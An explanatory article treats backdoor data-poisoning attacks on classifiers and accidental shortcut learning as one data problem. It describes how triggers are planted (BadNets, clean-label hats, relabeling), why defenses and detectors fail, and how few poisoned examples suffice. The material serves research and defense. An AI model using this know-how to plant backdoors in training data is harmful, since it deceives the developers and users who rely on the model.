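# Backdoors and accidental shortcuts as one data problem

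## What are backdoors and accidental shortcuts, and why compare them?

In machine learning, a backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data. The model behaves normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, and then it gives the output the attacker wants. A shortcut is a false rule that a model picks up by accident from ordinary data, such as recognizing cows by the grass they usually stand on. Research on backdoors developed in computer security, while research on shortcuts developed among people who wanted to know why accurate models fail on unfamiliar data. But in both cases the training data link a feature of the input to an output that the feature should not control, and since 2021 a few papers have treated the two as versions of one problem.

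### How a classifier comes to use the wrong feature

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. An image classifier takes in pixel values as a list of numbers and returns a probability for every class; the class with the highest probability counts as its answer. What it computes in between depends on its parameters, which can number in the millions. To set them, developers collect examples with known labels and run a training algorithm that searches for the parameters with the smallest total error on those examples:

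$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i),\, z_i\big)$$

Here $F_\Theta$ is the classifier with parameters $\Theta$, $x_i$ is one of the $S$ training inputs, $z_i$ is its label, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the classifier's answer is from that label.

The formula contains inputs and labels, but not the reasons for the labels. Any feature that correlates with the label can therefore lower the loss, even if a person wouldn't accept it as a reason for the answer. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with pictures of stars and moons. In their training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position.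 A small standard network learned to classify by position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing when the experimenters moved the shapes.

Developers usually check a classifier on a test set of examples held back at random from the same collection as the training data. This exposes a model that has only memorized its training examples, but not one that has learned the stars-and-moons rule, because the test set has the same accidental pattern in its layout. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

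A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task, and a shortcut is the decision rule that a model builds on it. Definitions of "spurious" differ a little. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) characterizes these links by their tendency to change when real-world data shift. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines them by the task. For example, the scenery behind a bird is spurious if the aim is to sort birds by their bodies, but relevant if the aim is to sort them by habitat. On that definition, nobody can recognize a spurious correlation from the data alone, because they also need to know what the task is.

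Most datasets also contain the proper feature, so a model could use it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives two main reasons why models often don't. Training tends to settle on whatever is easier to learn (simplicity bias), and the false feature is sometimes the clearer signal. For example, a bird may be small, blurred or half hidden while the lake behind it is easy to recognize.

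### A square in the corner

Suppose a company trains a classifier on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Before training, an attacker takes 600 of the images that don't show a 7, pastes a small white square into the corner of each, and changes their labels to 7. The square is the trigger, and the 600 altered images are poisoned examples. The poisoning rate is their share of the training set, which is 1% here.

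A classifier that ignored the square would get nearly all of those 600 labels wrong. The rule "a square means 7" removes those errors and adds none, since no other image has a square. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) write this property of the poisoned data as $P(Y = y_t \mid Z \neq 0) = 1$. Whenever a trigger $Z$ is present, the label $Y$ is the attacker's target $y_t$. Outside the poisoned data, the trigger has no bearing on the label.

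Two numbers describe how well the attack went. Clean accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on test images without the square. The attack success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the classifier labels a 7 when the square is added. An attacker wants both to be high. Clean accuracy matters because a user would throw out a model that did badly on ordinary images.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) made this kind of attack well known with *BadNets*. They imagined a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network and accepts the result only if it reaches a set accuracy on the customer's own validation images. Their trigger for handwritten digits was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which was always dark in the original images. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so every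 backdoored network would have passed the customer's check. The networks gave the attacker's answer on at least 99.9% of images with the bright pixel. The attack still worked when backdoored images made up 10% of the training set, a much larger share than in the example above.

They then tested American traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as one of the triggers. The backdoored network classified about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues also put a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labeled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoor still had an effect after they retrained the network's final layers on Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9%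 on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger.

A more recent paper, *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), finds the same pattern in a simplified mathematical model, where clean accuracy stays at about 93% regardless of the attack success rate.

All of these are dirty-label attacks, meaning that the poisoned examples have wrong labels, and anyone who looked at one would see a 3 labeled as a 7. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the square only to images of 7s and leaves the labels unchanged. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) points out that a person who inspects both the images and the labels then finds nothing suspicious. The square still predicts the label perfectly, since every image with a square is labeled 7. But the classifier probably needs the square less, because the shape of the digit already accounts for the label.

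### Waterbirds on land

The standard example of an accidental shortcut is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built to study the problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The researchers cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. A rule that used only the background would therefore be right on 95% of the training images.

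The other 5% of each class form the minority groups, correctly labeled examples in which the usual link does not hold. The smaller of the two, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A standard network reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images. Sagawa and colleagues also scored each of the four combinations of bird and background separately, and the lowest score, called the worst-group accuracy, was 60.0%. Poor performance on a small group barely affects the average, since a network could fail on every waterbird on land and lose little more than one percentage point. The network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but still did not apply the right rule to new birds.

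Waterbirds was made by cutting and pasting images, so its shortcut is a deliberate imitation of an accidental one. Nobody arranged the shortcut in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and gender is the spurious feature because few of the blond people are men. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 images show blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

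| | Poisoned digits | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| False feature | White square | Water or land background |
| Training images in which it is present | 1% | All |
| How often it matches the label | Always | 95% of the time |
| Score that looks healthy | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy |
| Score that exposes the rule | Attack success rate | Worst-group accuracy |

The last two rows show why the two problems seem comparable. In both cases, the model gets a good overall score despite the false rule, and a tester can compute the score that exposes the rule only by knowing the feature beforehand. The middle rows show a difference. The background rule explains nearly the whole dataset, and about 1% of the images are waterbirds that contradict it. The square explains only 1% of the dataset, and no image contradicts it. A small, odd-looking set of examples therefore helps correct the false rule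 in the first dataset but teaches it in the second.

### How the two subjects met

For several years the two literatures had little to do with each other. In 2017, Gu and colleagues presented backdoors as a danger of outsourcing training and called for secure training methods and tools for inspecting networks. In 2020, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues sorted the known ways of tampering with training data into one scheme in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, also treating them as a security problem. The same year, Geirhos and colleagues brought together a different set of problems, including dataset bias and the "Clever Hans" effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face.

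The link between backdoors and shortcuts first appeared in 2021, when Manoj and Blum remarked in one sentence of their related work review that backdoor attacks can be thought of as exploiting spurious features. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) made a fuller case for a related kind of poisoning, in which the attacker plants no trigger and wants to make a dataset useless for training. The paper shows that even very simple models can fit the added noise, and concludes that the noise works as a shortcut. It also notes that, unlike natural shortcuts, the noise is too faint to see and is mixed in with the useful features.

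Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, were interested in privacy and in spurious correlations too rare for the usual remedies. They added a small pattern to a few training images from one class, without changing the labels, and found that networks learned to associate the pattern with that class. This is the same procedure as clean-label poisoning, under a different name.

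In *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) proposed a defense for text classifiers in which an attacker makes a meaningless word such as "mb" go with the label "negative". They took a statistic that other researchers had used to find accidental links between words and labels, and deleted the training examples where it was extreme. Later surveys included the connection in their definitions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* classes poisoning as an intentional source of spurious correlations, alongside accidents of sampling, and Liu and colleagues define the trigger itself as a spurious feature. They add that the two fields remain largely separate and that only a few works explore the connection.

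Work from 2026 largely assumes the connection. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) treats the natural backdoors it finds in models of program code as a form of shortcut learning. Natural backdoors are triggers that work on a model even though nobody tampered with its data. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a deliberately simple side branch to an image network. Early in training, this branch responds more strongly to the trigger than the main network does and performs worse on ordinary images.

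### Three claims

Anyone who calls backdoors and shortcuts one problem is making at least three claims, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the others.

*A planted trigger and a natural spurious feature look alike in the data.* They are the same kind of thing under Liu and colleagues' definition, but they can still be easy to tell apart. He and colleagues' defense relies on a difference of degree, because the triggers in their poisoned datasets were associated with their labels far more strongly than ordinary words were.

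Data-quality control means looking through a dataset for accidental defects such as wrong labels, duplicates, gaps or imbalance. These checks can miss both accidental shortcuts and backdoors, but they may catch some backdoors. A check for wrong labels finds nothing in Waterbirds or in clean-label poisoning, because every label is right. Dirty-label examples are mislabeled, so the same check might well find the poisoned digits while still missing the background shortcut in Waterbirds.

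A defense against backdoors may also work against accidental shortcuts, and vice versa. Both *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* and Liu and colleagues suggest that the two fields could exchange methods, though mostly as a proposal for future work. Similarity in the data would not be enough for a defense to transfer. Giving extra weight to rare, hard examples should help a model learn from the 56 waterbirds on land, but it could also help the model learn the backdoor from the 600 digits with a square in the corner.

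## Can a planted trigger be told from a natural feature in the data?

The white square on the poisoned digits seems easy to find because no ordinary digit has one, but an attacker can choose a trigger that ordinary images do contain. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nothing in the data distinguishes the trigger from a natural feature in that case, and that every defense therefore relies on an assumption about the attack or the clean data.

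They challenge the common practice of treating poisoned examples as outliers. The idea comes from robust statistics, where an analyst might know that 95% of some measurements follow a bell curve and that an opponent chose the rest. The analyst can calculate how far from the center a genuine measurement is likely to fall, and distrust anything further out. But researchers have almost no formal description of how images in a dataset are distributed, so they can't calculate how unusual a photo of a cat in a hat should be.

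Khaddaj and colleagues start from a definition that covers planted and natural patterns alike. A feature is any yes-or-no question about an input, which they write as a function $\phi$ that returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. The feature's support is the set of training examples for which the answer is yes:

$$\Phi(S) = \{(x, y) \in S \mid \phi(x) = 1\}$$

Here $S$ is the training set, $x$ an input and $y$ its label. "Has cat ears" is a feature, and so is "has a white square in the corner", whose support among the digits is the 600 poisoned images. The function $\phi$ depends only on the input, not on its label or on how the image was made. A trigger is therefore a feature by definition, and the remaining question is whether anything else in the data distinguishes it from a natural feature.

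### Hats and tennis balls

Khaddaj and colleagues offer two demonstrations on ImageNet, a large public collection of labeled photographs. For the first, they rendered hats in 3D software, pasted them onto some of the cat photographs, and left the labels unchanged. They then trained a model on the result and added hats to test images from other classes. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, they report that the model most often classified the images with hats as "cat".

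This is clean-label poisoning, and someone looking through the images would just see cats in hats. The pasted hats were only somewhat realistic, but more careful editing or an image generator could probably make them look real.

The second demonstration involves no tampering. Most images in ImageNet's "tennis ball" class contain a small yellow ball. When the researchers laid a small yellow circle over a picture of something else, the model tended to answer "tennis ball". They also cite CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, where adding antlers to other images makes models more likely to answer "deer".

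The tennis ball is weaker evidence about shortcuts than it first appears, because a yellow ball is what the "tennis ball" class is meant to identify, just as antlers belong to deer. The models in these cases rely on a relevant feature but give it too much weight when the rest of the picture disagrees. A closer match would be a feature that should not determine the class. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2023) found such features in ImageNet and showed that a class's harmful spurious feature can by itself make a classifier predict that class.

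In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) started from the dataset instead of a model, searching ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels. They used statistical controls to discard links that could be chance, then confirmed that the remaining patterns change predictions in a predictable direction. The patterns worked on models with different architectures, which suggests that the weakness comes from the data rather than from one network.

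Whether a natural feature counts as a backdoor depends partly on the definition. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on detecting backdoors, uses the term "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan", another name for a backdoor, implies that somebody intended to manipulate the model. The report adds that a backdoor detector might still mistake a clean model with such a vulnerability for a trojaned one.

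An attacker can also use a feature that is already in the photographs and change only the labels. *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) studies physical backdoors, whose triggers are real objects in the scene. These backdoors resist most of the defenses designed for digital patterns, but research on them requires many photographs that show the trigger object together with whatever the attacker wants misclassified. Wenger and colleagues searched public image sets for such photographs and found usable triggers among objects that already appear together. An attacker can therefore create poisoned examples by relabeling the right photographs, without altering any pixels. Because the labels are wrong, this attack is easier to catch by checking labels than the hats were.

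### What existing defenses assume

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defenses into four families by what each family assumes, and they describe a case where each assumption fails.

A network computes a long list of intermediate numbers for each image before it produces an answer. Many defenders assume that these lists differ between poisoned and clean images, so they search them for outliers. This catches a broad range of attacks, but an attacker who knows about the method can design poisoned images whose intermediate numbers resemble those of clean ones.

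Others rely on assumptions about the trigger, most often that it is small or has a certain shape. The hat defeats them because it can cover a good part of the picture without looking suspicious. People expect to see hats in photographs.

Defenders can also ignore the trigger's appearance and look at how the poisoned examples affect learning. This approach assumes that poisoned examples don't improve the model's accuracy on clean images. That is reasonable for a 3 labeled as a 7, which teaches the model something false about 3s. Khaddaj and colleagues report that one defense of this kind had achieved the best results so far against a range of attacks. But a well-made clean-label attack can break the assumption, because a correctly labeled picture of a cat in a hat can still help the model recognize cats.

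The fourth assumption is that every feature a model needs appears in more clean examples than an attacker can alter. If this holds, a developer can split the training set into many parts, train a separate model on each, and let the models vote. Each poisoned example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. The developer can therefore guarantee that no attack below a certain size will change the outcome, whatever the trigger looks like.

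The data cause trouble here even without an attacker. Many useful features are rare, and the vote that suppresses the poison suppresses them too. If Waterbirds were split into 200 parts, its 56 images of waterbirds on land could appear in at most 56 of them. In practice, developers who want to keep accuracy competitive can guarantee protection against only a limited number of poisoned examples.

These cases show that each assumption can fail, but not how often it fails against the attacks developers are likely to meet. A defense that forces the attacker to do more work may still be worth having.

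### How far the argument goes

Khaddaj and colleagues call triggers "fundamentally indistinguishable" from natural features unless one makes strong assumptions about the data. They support this with examples rather than a formal proof, but a thought experiment makes the central point rigorous. Suppose two identical datasets both include some pictures of cats in hats. The cats in the first dataset were wearing hats when they were photographed, while an attacker pasted the hats into the second without leaving a trace. A detector that examines only the dataset has to classify both the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them.

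This reasoning applies only when the trigger could have arisen naturally and the detector has nothing but the dataset. A white square on 600 differently shaped digits, all labeled 7, has no believable innocent explanation. Outside knowledge can also help distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature. People know a lot about cats and how often they wear hats, even though nobody can write down the full distribution of natural images.

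Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that even complete knowledge of the clean data is not enough for a detector that has to work against every possible attack. In their setup, clean examples come from a distribution $P_0$ and backdoored ones from another distribution $P_b$. A fair coin decides whether the training set is entirely clean or a mixture of the two, and the detector has to determine which. It is given the whole training set and the exact $P_0$, but not $P_b$.

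The two distributions must also be very different. Pichler and colleagues measure this by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example, and they require a distance of at least $1 - \beta$ for some small $\beta$. If the number of possible examples, $|\mathcal{X}|$, is infinite, there is always some pair of distributions on which the detector does no better than guessing. If the number is finite but large, keeping the error rate down to $\alpha$ takes a training set of at least roughly

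$$N \gtrsim \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\log\tfrac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

examples. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, this comes to about $10^{942}$ examples for grayscale images of handwritten digits. Only tiny tables of data, such as a classic set of flower measurements, have a bound that anyone could meet.

Two distributions can be nearly separate and still be hard to tell apart. Suppose clean images are drawn at random from an enormous pool, and the attacker draws only from a secret thousandth of it. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.999, but the clean source could have produced any image the attacker uses. The only clue would be that the attacker's images repeat too often, and even a thousandth of the pool is so large that repeats almost never occur.

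The example also shows why the theorem is less discouraging than it sounds. Drawing from a secret thousandth of the pool need not harm the model, and the theorem covers attacks whether or not they work. A defender who cares only about attacks that change the model's behavior has an easier task, and the theorem doesn't settle whether that task is possible. Pichler and colleagues also give a separate toy example in which the attack does work. The attacker altered about half of 150 data points, enough to move the boundary between two classes, without changing the one statistic the detector checked. To do this, the attacker had to know the statistic beforehand.

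Pichler and colleagues also identify conditions under which detection is possible. The bound disappears if clean and backdoored examples never overlap. The white square comes close to this case, because a defender who knows that real digits never have one can treat a single square as evidence of tampering. Hats are different because some cats wear them. Manoj and Blum reach more hopeful results in their own formal model. They prove that some learning problems can't be backdoored and that, under certain assumptions, a developer can detect backdoors in a training set by adversarial training (training the model to withstand deliberate changes to its inputs).

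### What outside knowledge adds

In the thought experiment with the two datasets, a reliable record of where each image came from, called provenance, would immediately show whether the feature was planted. Provenance is evidence from outside the dataset, so it can distinguish the two cases even when the data look alike. In the hat example, the defender could compare each photograph with its original.

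Provenance helps less in cases like the tennis-ball trigger, which works even though the images behind it have a clean history. The provenance record also has to cover the labels. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, planted a backdoor with a 99.7% attack success rate by relabeling 1% of ImageNet's training images, without altering the images themselves.

A defender can also compare the training set with a trusted sample, a small set of examples that the attacker could not have touched. Suppose the sample is 200 photographs of cats and none of the cats is wearing a hat. If 10% of the cats in the training set wear hats, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, because the probability of drawing 200 cats without hats at that rate is $0.9^{200}$, or less than one in a billion. But if only 0.1% of the training cats wear hats, the comparison reveals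 very little, because a clean sample of 200 would contain no hats about 82% of the time. The defender also has to think of counting hats, and has to be sure that the trusted photographs come from the same kind of source as the training set. Otherwise, an ordinary difference between collections could look like an attack.

This fits the theory of Pichler and colleagues, in which no amount of trusted data is enough when the attacker may use any distribution, because the size of the trusted sample doesn't appear in their bound. But if the possible attacks are limited so that a method can learn to recognize foreign examples from clean ones alone, a defender who has the training set and enough trusted data can do almost as well as one who knows both distributions exactly.

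### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one that doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like. They assume the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature's strength is how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it.

To define this precisely, they imagine training many models on random subsets $S'$ of the training set. For an example $z$, the model output $f(z; S')$ is the margin, the score that the model gives to the example's own label minus the highest score that it gives to any other class. A positive margin means that the model's answer agrees with the label. In a dirty-label attack, that label is the attacker's target. The output function $g_\phi(k)$ is the average margin on examples with the feature when exactly $k$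 other examples with the feature were in training:

$$g_\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \Phi(S)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[f(z; S') \;\big|\; |\Phi(S')| = k,\; z \notin S'\big]\Big]$$

The condition $z \notin S'$ ensures that the model hasn't simply memorized the example. Strength is the gain from one more example:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

Suppose that a small set of digits has three features, each with a support of six images. The margins below are invented for illustration.

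| Other examples with the feature in training, $k$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square, label changed to 7 | −6 | −5 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 in an unusual handwriting style | −4 | −3 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 with a bar through the stem | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

If models train on random halves of the data, each half will contain about three of the six images with a given feature, so $k = 3$ is the natural place to compare the features. At $k = 3$, the square has a strength of $3 - 0 = 3$ and the unusual 4s have a strength of 2. The barred 7s have a strength of only 0.1 because the model recognizes them well enough without help.

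The formal assumption has the same shape. If the trigger $\phi_p$ has a support of $p$ examples and each model trains on a fraction $\alpha$ of the data (a different $\alpha$ from the error rate above), then every other feature $\phi$ with a support of the same size satisfies

$$s_{\phi_p}(\alpha p) \geq \delta + s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

for some positive gap $\delta$. In the invented example, the gap is 1.

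This assumption is appealing because it is connected to the attack's success. A model trained without poisoned examples should not give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present, so $g_{\phi_p}(0)$ is low. If the attack works, $g_{\phi_p}(p)$ is high, so the function must rise steeply somewhere in between. For the square, the margin rises by 10 over five steps, so at least one step must add 2 or more. Khaddaj and colleagues add that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a more effective trigger, and a defense would have no reason to single out the attacker's choice.

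They measured the rise on CIFAR-10. They put a small red square on 1% of the training images, relabeled those images as one class, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. As more poisoned images entered training, the margin rose steadily on images with the square and stayed flat on clean images.

A trigger's effect can rise steeply at one number of poisoned images and still look weak if the defender measures it at another. In one of their other tests, Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned 5% of the images, and the attack succeeded 96% of the time, but the trigger's measured strength was about zero. They had trained models on random halves of the data. Each half contained so many poisoned images that the model had already learned the trigger fully, and one more made no difference. The strength reappeared when they trained on random subsets of 30% instead.

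The claim that a stronger feature would make a better trigger is also open to doubt. An attacker can paste a white square onto any digit. An unusual way of writing a 4 may also be a strong feature, but the attacker can't add it to a 3 without turning the 3 into a 4. For a natural feature, $g_\phi$ measures how well models recognize the images that already have it, not how well adding it to other images would change the models' predictions.

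This is why a defense built on the assumption, such as the detector that Khaddaj and colleagues develop, can flag clean examples. If nobody had poisoned the digits in the table, the unusual 4s would be the strongest feature, and the defense would flag them first. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because each additional picture of the breed quickly improves a model's accuracy on it. Removing those pictures would make the model less accurate on a breed it should recognize.

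The paper's examples of weak features, "sky" and "grass", are the kind of background that produces accidental shortcuts. More than a thousand training images in Waterbirds show water, so adding one more should barely change the model's output, even though the model depends heavily on the background. A search for the strongest feature could therefore find a planted square or a rare dog breed but miss a background shortcut, which is the most familiar kind.

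## How few examples does a model need to learn a false rule?

The attacker in the digits example altered 600 images, but a model can learn a false rule from far fewer. Image networks have begun to link a pattern to a class after one to three examples, and language models with billions of parameters have learned a backdoor from 250 documents. But in these experiments, the pattern is absent or nearly absent from the rest of the data. Most well-known shortcuts rely on features that appear throughout the data, so these numbers don't apply directly to them.

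### One to three images

Yang and colleagues used three public image sets: one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, with 60,000 training images each, and CIFAR-10, with 50,000. In each set, they picked a target class, such as the digit 0, and added a pattern to some of its images, starting with just one image.

The experiments used seven patterns. Three were small marks of increasing strength, and three were fixed grids of random noise that covered the whole image, from faint to strong. The seventh resembled the main feature of a different class, so that an image of a 0 also contained something like a 1.

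To measure what a network had learned, they defined a spurious score. Let $f_c(x)$ be the probability that the network gives to the target class $c$ for a test image $x$, and let $x'$ be the same image with the pattern added. The score is the fraction of test images for which

$$f_c(x') - f_c(x) > \epsilon$$

The threshold $\epsilon$ is set to one divided by the number of classes. With ten classes, an image counts if the pattern raises the probability of the target class by more than 10 percentage points.

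With the strongest noise pattern, altering three images was enough to raise the score significantly in all six combinations of dataset and target class. In some cases, altering a single image among 60,000 was enough.

The score can rise without the network giving more wrong answers. If the pattern raises the probability of "0" from 5% to 20%, the image counts toward the score, but the network may still answer correctly. Yang and colleagues also measured accuracy on test images with the pattern, and it started to drop further at around 10 to 100 altered images. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, it stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% across all the networks.

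Scores tended to be higher for patterns that changed the image more, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.98 depending on the dataset. Simple fully connected networks learned the strongest small mark from fewer than 100 images, while the deeper networks tested on CIFAR-10 did not learn the small marks. The figure of one to three images therefore applies to strong noise across the whole image, not to a small square in the corner.

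To test natural features, Yang and colleagues used NICO++, a collection of photographs labeled by both object and context, such as an airplane in autumn scenery. In each trial, they removed one context from the training set, then put back a few photographs of a single class in that context. They counted how often the network mistook other objects in the same context for that class. Adding ten photographs, about 0.02% of the training images, increased these errors by a statistically significant amount in five of nine trials.

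This setup resembles a backdoor more than an ordinary photo collection, because autumn scenery appeared only in the airplane images and so predicted "airplane" perfectly. In most real collections, a few other objects would probably appear in autumn scenery too.

Even so, rare accidental correlations occur. Yang and colleagues cite a face classifier whose training set included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier assigned "Tony Blair" a higher probability for any image with a pink background.

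### A calculation with one weight

A small calculation shows how so few examples can be enough. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a classifier adds up its evidence and answers +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. All of its weights are fixed except one, $w$, which multiplies the size of the trigger, $s$. The trigger appears in $k$ training examples, and on each of them the rest of the model falls short of the label by a leftover error $r$. Training then chooses the $w$ that minimizes

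$$k(r - ws)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

where $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \frac{ksr}{ks^2 + \lambda}$$

The trigger adds $ws$ to a new input's total. If the total was −1, the answer flips when $ws$ is greater than 1. The table uses $\lambda = 1$.

| Training examples with the trigger | $k$ | $s$ | $r$ | $w$ | $ws$ | New total |
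|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten with a wrong label | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1.82 | 1.82 | +0.82 |
| One with a wrong label and a larger trigger | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 1.80 | +0.80 |
| Ten with a right label, nearly fitted already | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.82 |

One example with a trigger three times as large has almost the same effect as ten with the original trigger, because the size of the trigger is squared in the denominator. The label matters because $ws$ can never exceed $r$. If the rest of the model already fits the examples to within 0.2, adding more of them will never flip the answer, unless the attacker uses a larger trigger on the new input than in training.

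Yang and colleagues left the labels unchanged and still saw an effect. Strong noise hides much of the original image, so their networks probably couldn't fit the altered images using the object alone, which would have left a large $r$.

The formula doesn't include the number of clean examples. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so $w$ has no effect on their error. Adding a million more wouldn't change the required number of poisoned examples, as long as the penalty $\lambda$ stays fixed. If developers increase $\lambda$ in proportion to the dataset, the required number grows too.

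The first examples also have the largest effect. With $s = 1$ and $r = 2$, the first example raises $ws$ by 1.00 and the tenth raises it by 0.02. The trigger's feature strength, which is the gain from one more example, shrinks even as its total effect grows from 1.00 after one example to 1.82 after ten.

Yang and colleagues found a similar curve in a linear regression model with two classes. Let $\gamma$ be the share of the target class that has the pattern, $\lVert x_{sp} \rVert$ the size of the pattern, and $\sigma_{sp}^2$ the amount by which ordinary inputs vary in the same direction. When $\gamma$ is small, the pattern's effect on the output is roughly proportional to

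$$\gamma \, \frac{\lVert x_{sp} \rVert^2}{\sigma_{sp}^2 + \lambda}$$

They call the jump near zero a phase transition, although in the formula it is a steep, continuous rise that levels off. If $\lVert x_{sp} \rVert^2$ is 500 times $\sigma_{sp}^2$ and there is no penalty, the effect reaches half its maximum by the time 0.4% of the class has the pattern.

The formula suggests two remedies: adding random noise to the training inputs, which increases $\sigma_{sp}^2$, and strengthening weight decay, which increases $\lambda$. In tests on real networks, suitable amounts of either lowered the spurious score and improved accuracy on images with the pattern, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Neither removed the correlation completely. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training update, did not help without lowering accuracy.

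Yang and colleagues also tried deleting the altered images after training. They continued training without those images for as long as the original training had taken, and separately approximated the network that would have resulted without them. Neither method changed the spurious scores much. The one-weight example suggests why. Without the trigger examples, the remaining data don't affect $w$, so only the penalty pushes it back toward zero. A developer who finds poisoned images after training may therefore have to retrain from scratch.

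### Room for an extra rule

The classifier in the calculation can use $w$ for the trigger because it doesn't need that weight for ordinary inputs. Manoj and Blum define memorization capacity as a measure of this spare room.

They consider a learner that chooses from a set of classifiers $\mathcal{H}$, one of which, $h^*$, is always right. Take $k$ separate groups of inputs, $X_1, \dots, X_k$, and assign each group an answer $b_i$ of +1 or −1. The learner can memorize these groups if, for every possible assignment, $\mathcal{H}$ contains a classifier $\hat{h}$ such that

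$$\hat{h}(x) = b_i \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\hat{h}(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of ordinary data. In words, the classifier can give any answer at all on the extra groups and still be right on ordinary inputs. The memorization capacity is the largest $k$ for which such groups exist.

If inputs have $d$ dimensions but ordinary data vary in only $m$ of them, a linear classifier has a spare capacity of at least $d - m$. The corner pixel that Gu and colleagues used as a trigger is a dimension that ordinary data leave unused, since it was dark in every original digit. Manoj and Blum describe a class of linear classifiers whose data fill a whole convex region. These classifiers have no spare capacity, because changing their answer in one place also causes mistakes on ordinary inputs.

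Their main theorems make this capacity decisive. If it is at least 1 for groups that the attacker can reach by adding a trigger, a backdoor attack exists. If it is 0, no attack can meet their conditions for success, which include a classifier that fits the clean and poisoned training data perfectly. The number of poisoned examples that suffices is on the order of

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

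Here $\epsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and $\delta$ is the probability that the whole attack fails. $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$ measures the classifiers' flexibility as the largest number of points they can label in every possible way.

As in the one-weight example, this expression doesn't depend on the number of clean examples, so an attack can still work as the attacker's share of the data shrinks toward zero. But the number of poisoned examples it gives can be large. For linear classifiers on images with 784 pixels, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$ is 785. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the expression comes to about 7,900 poisoned images before any constant factor, far more than the 600 in the digits example.

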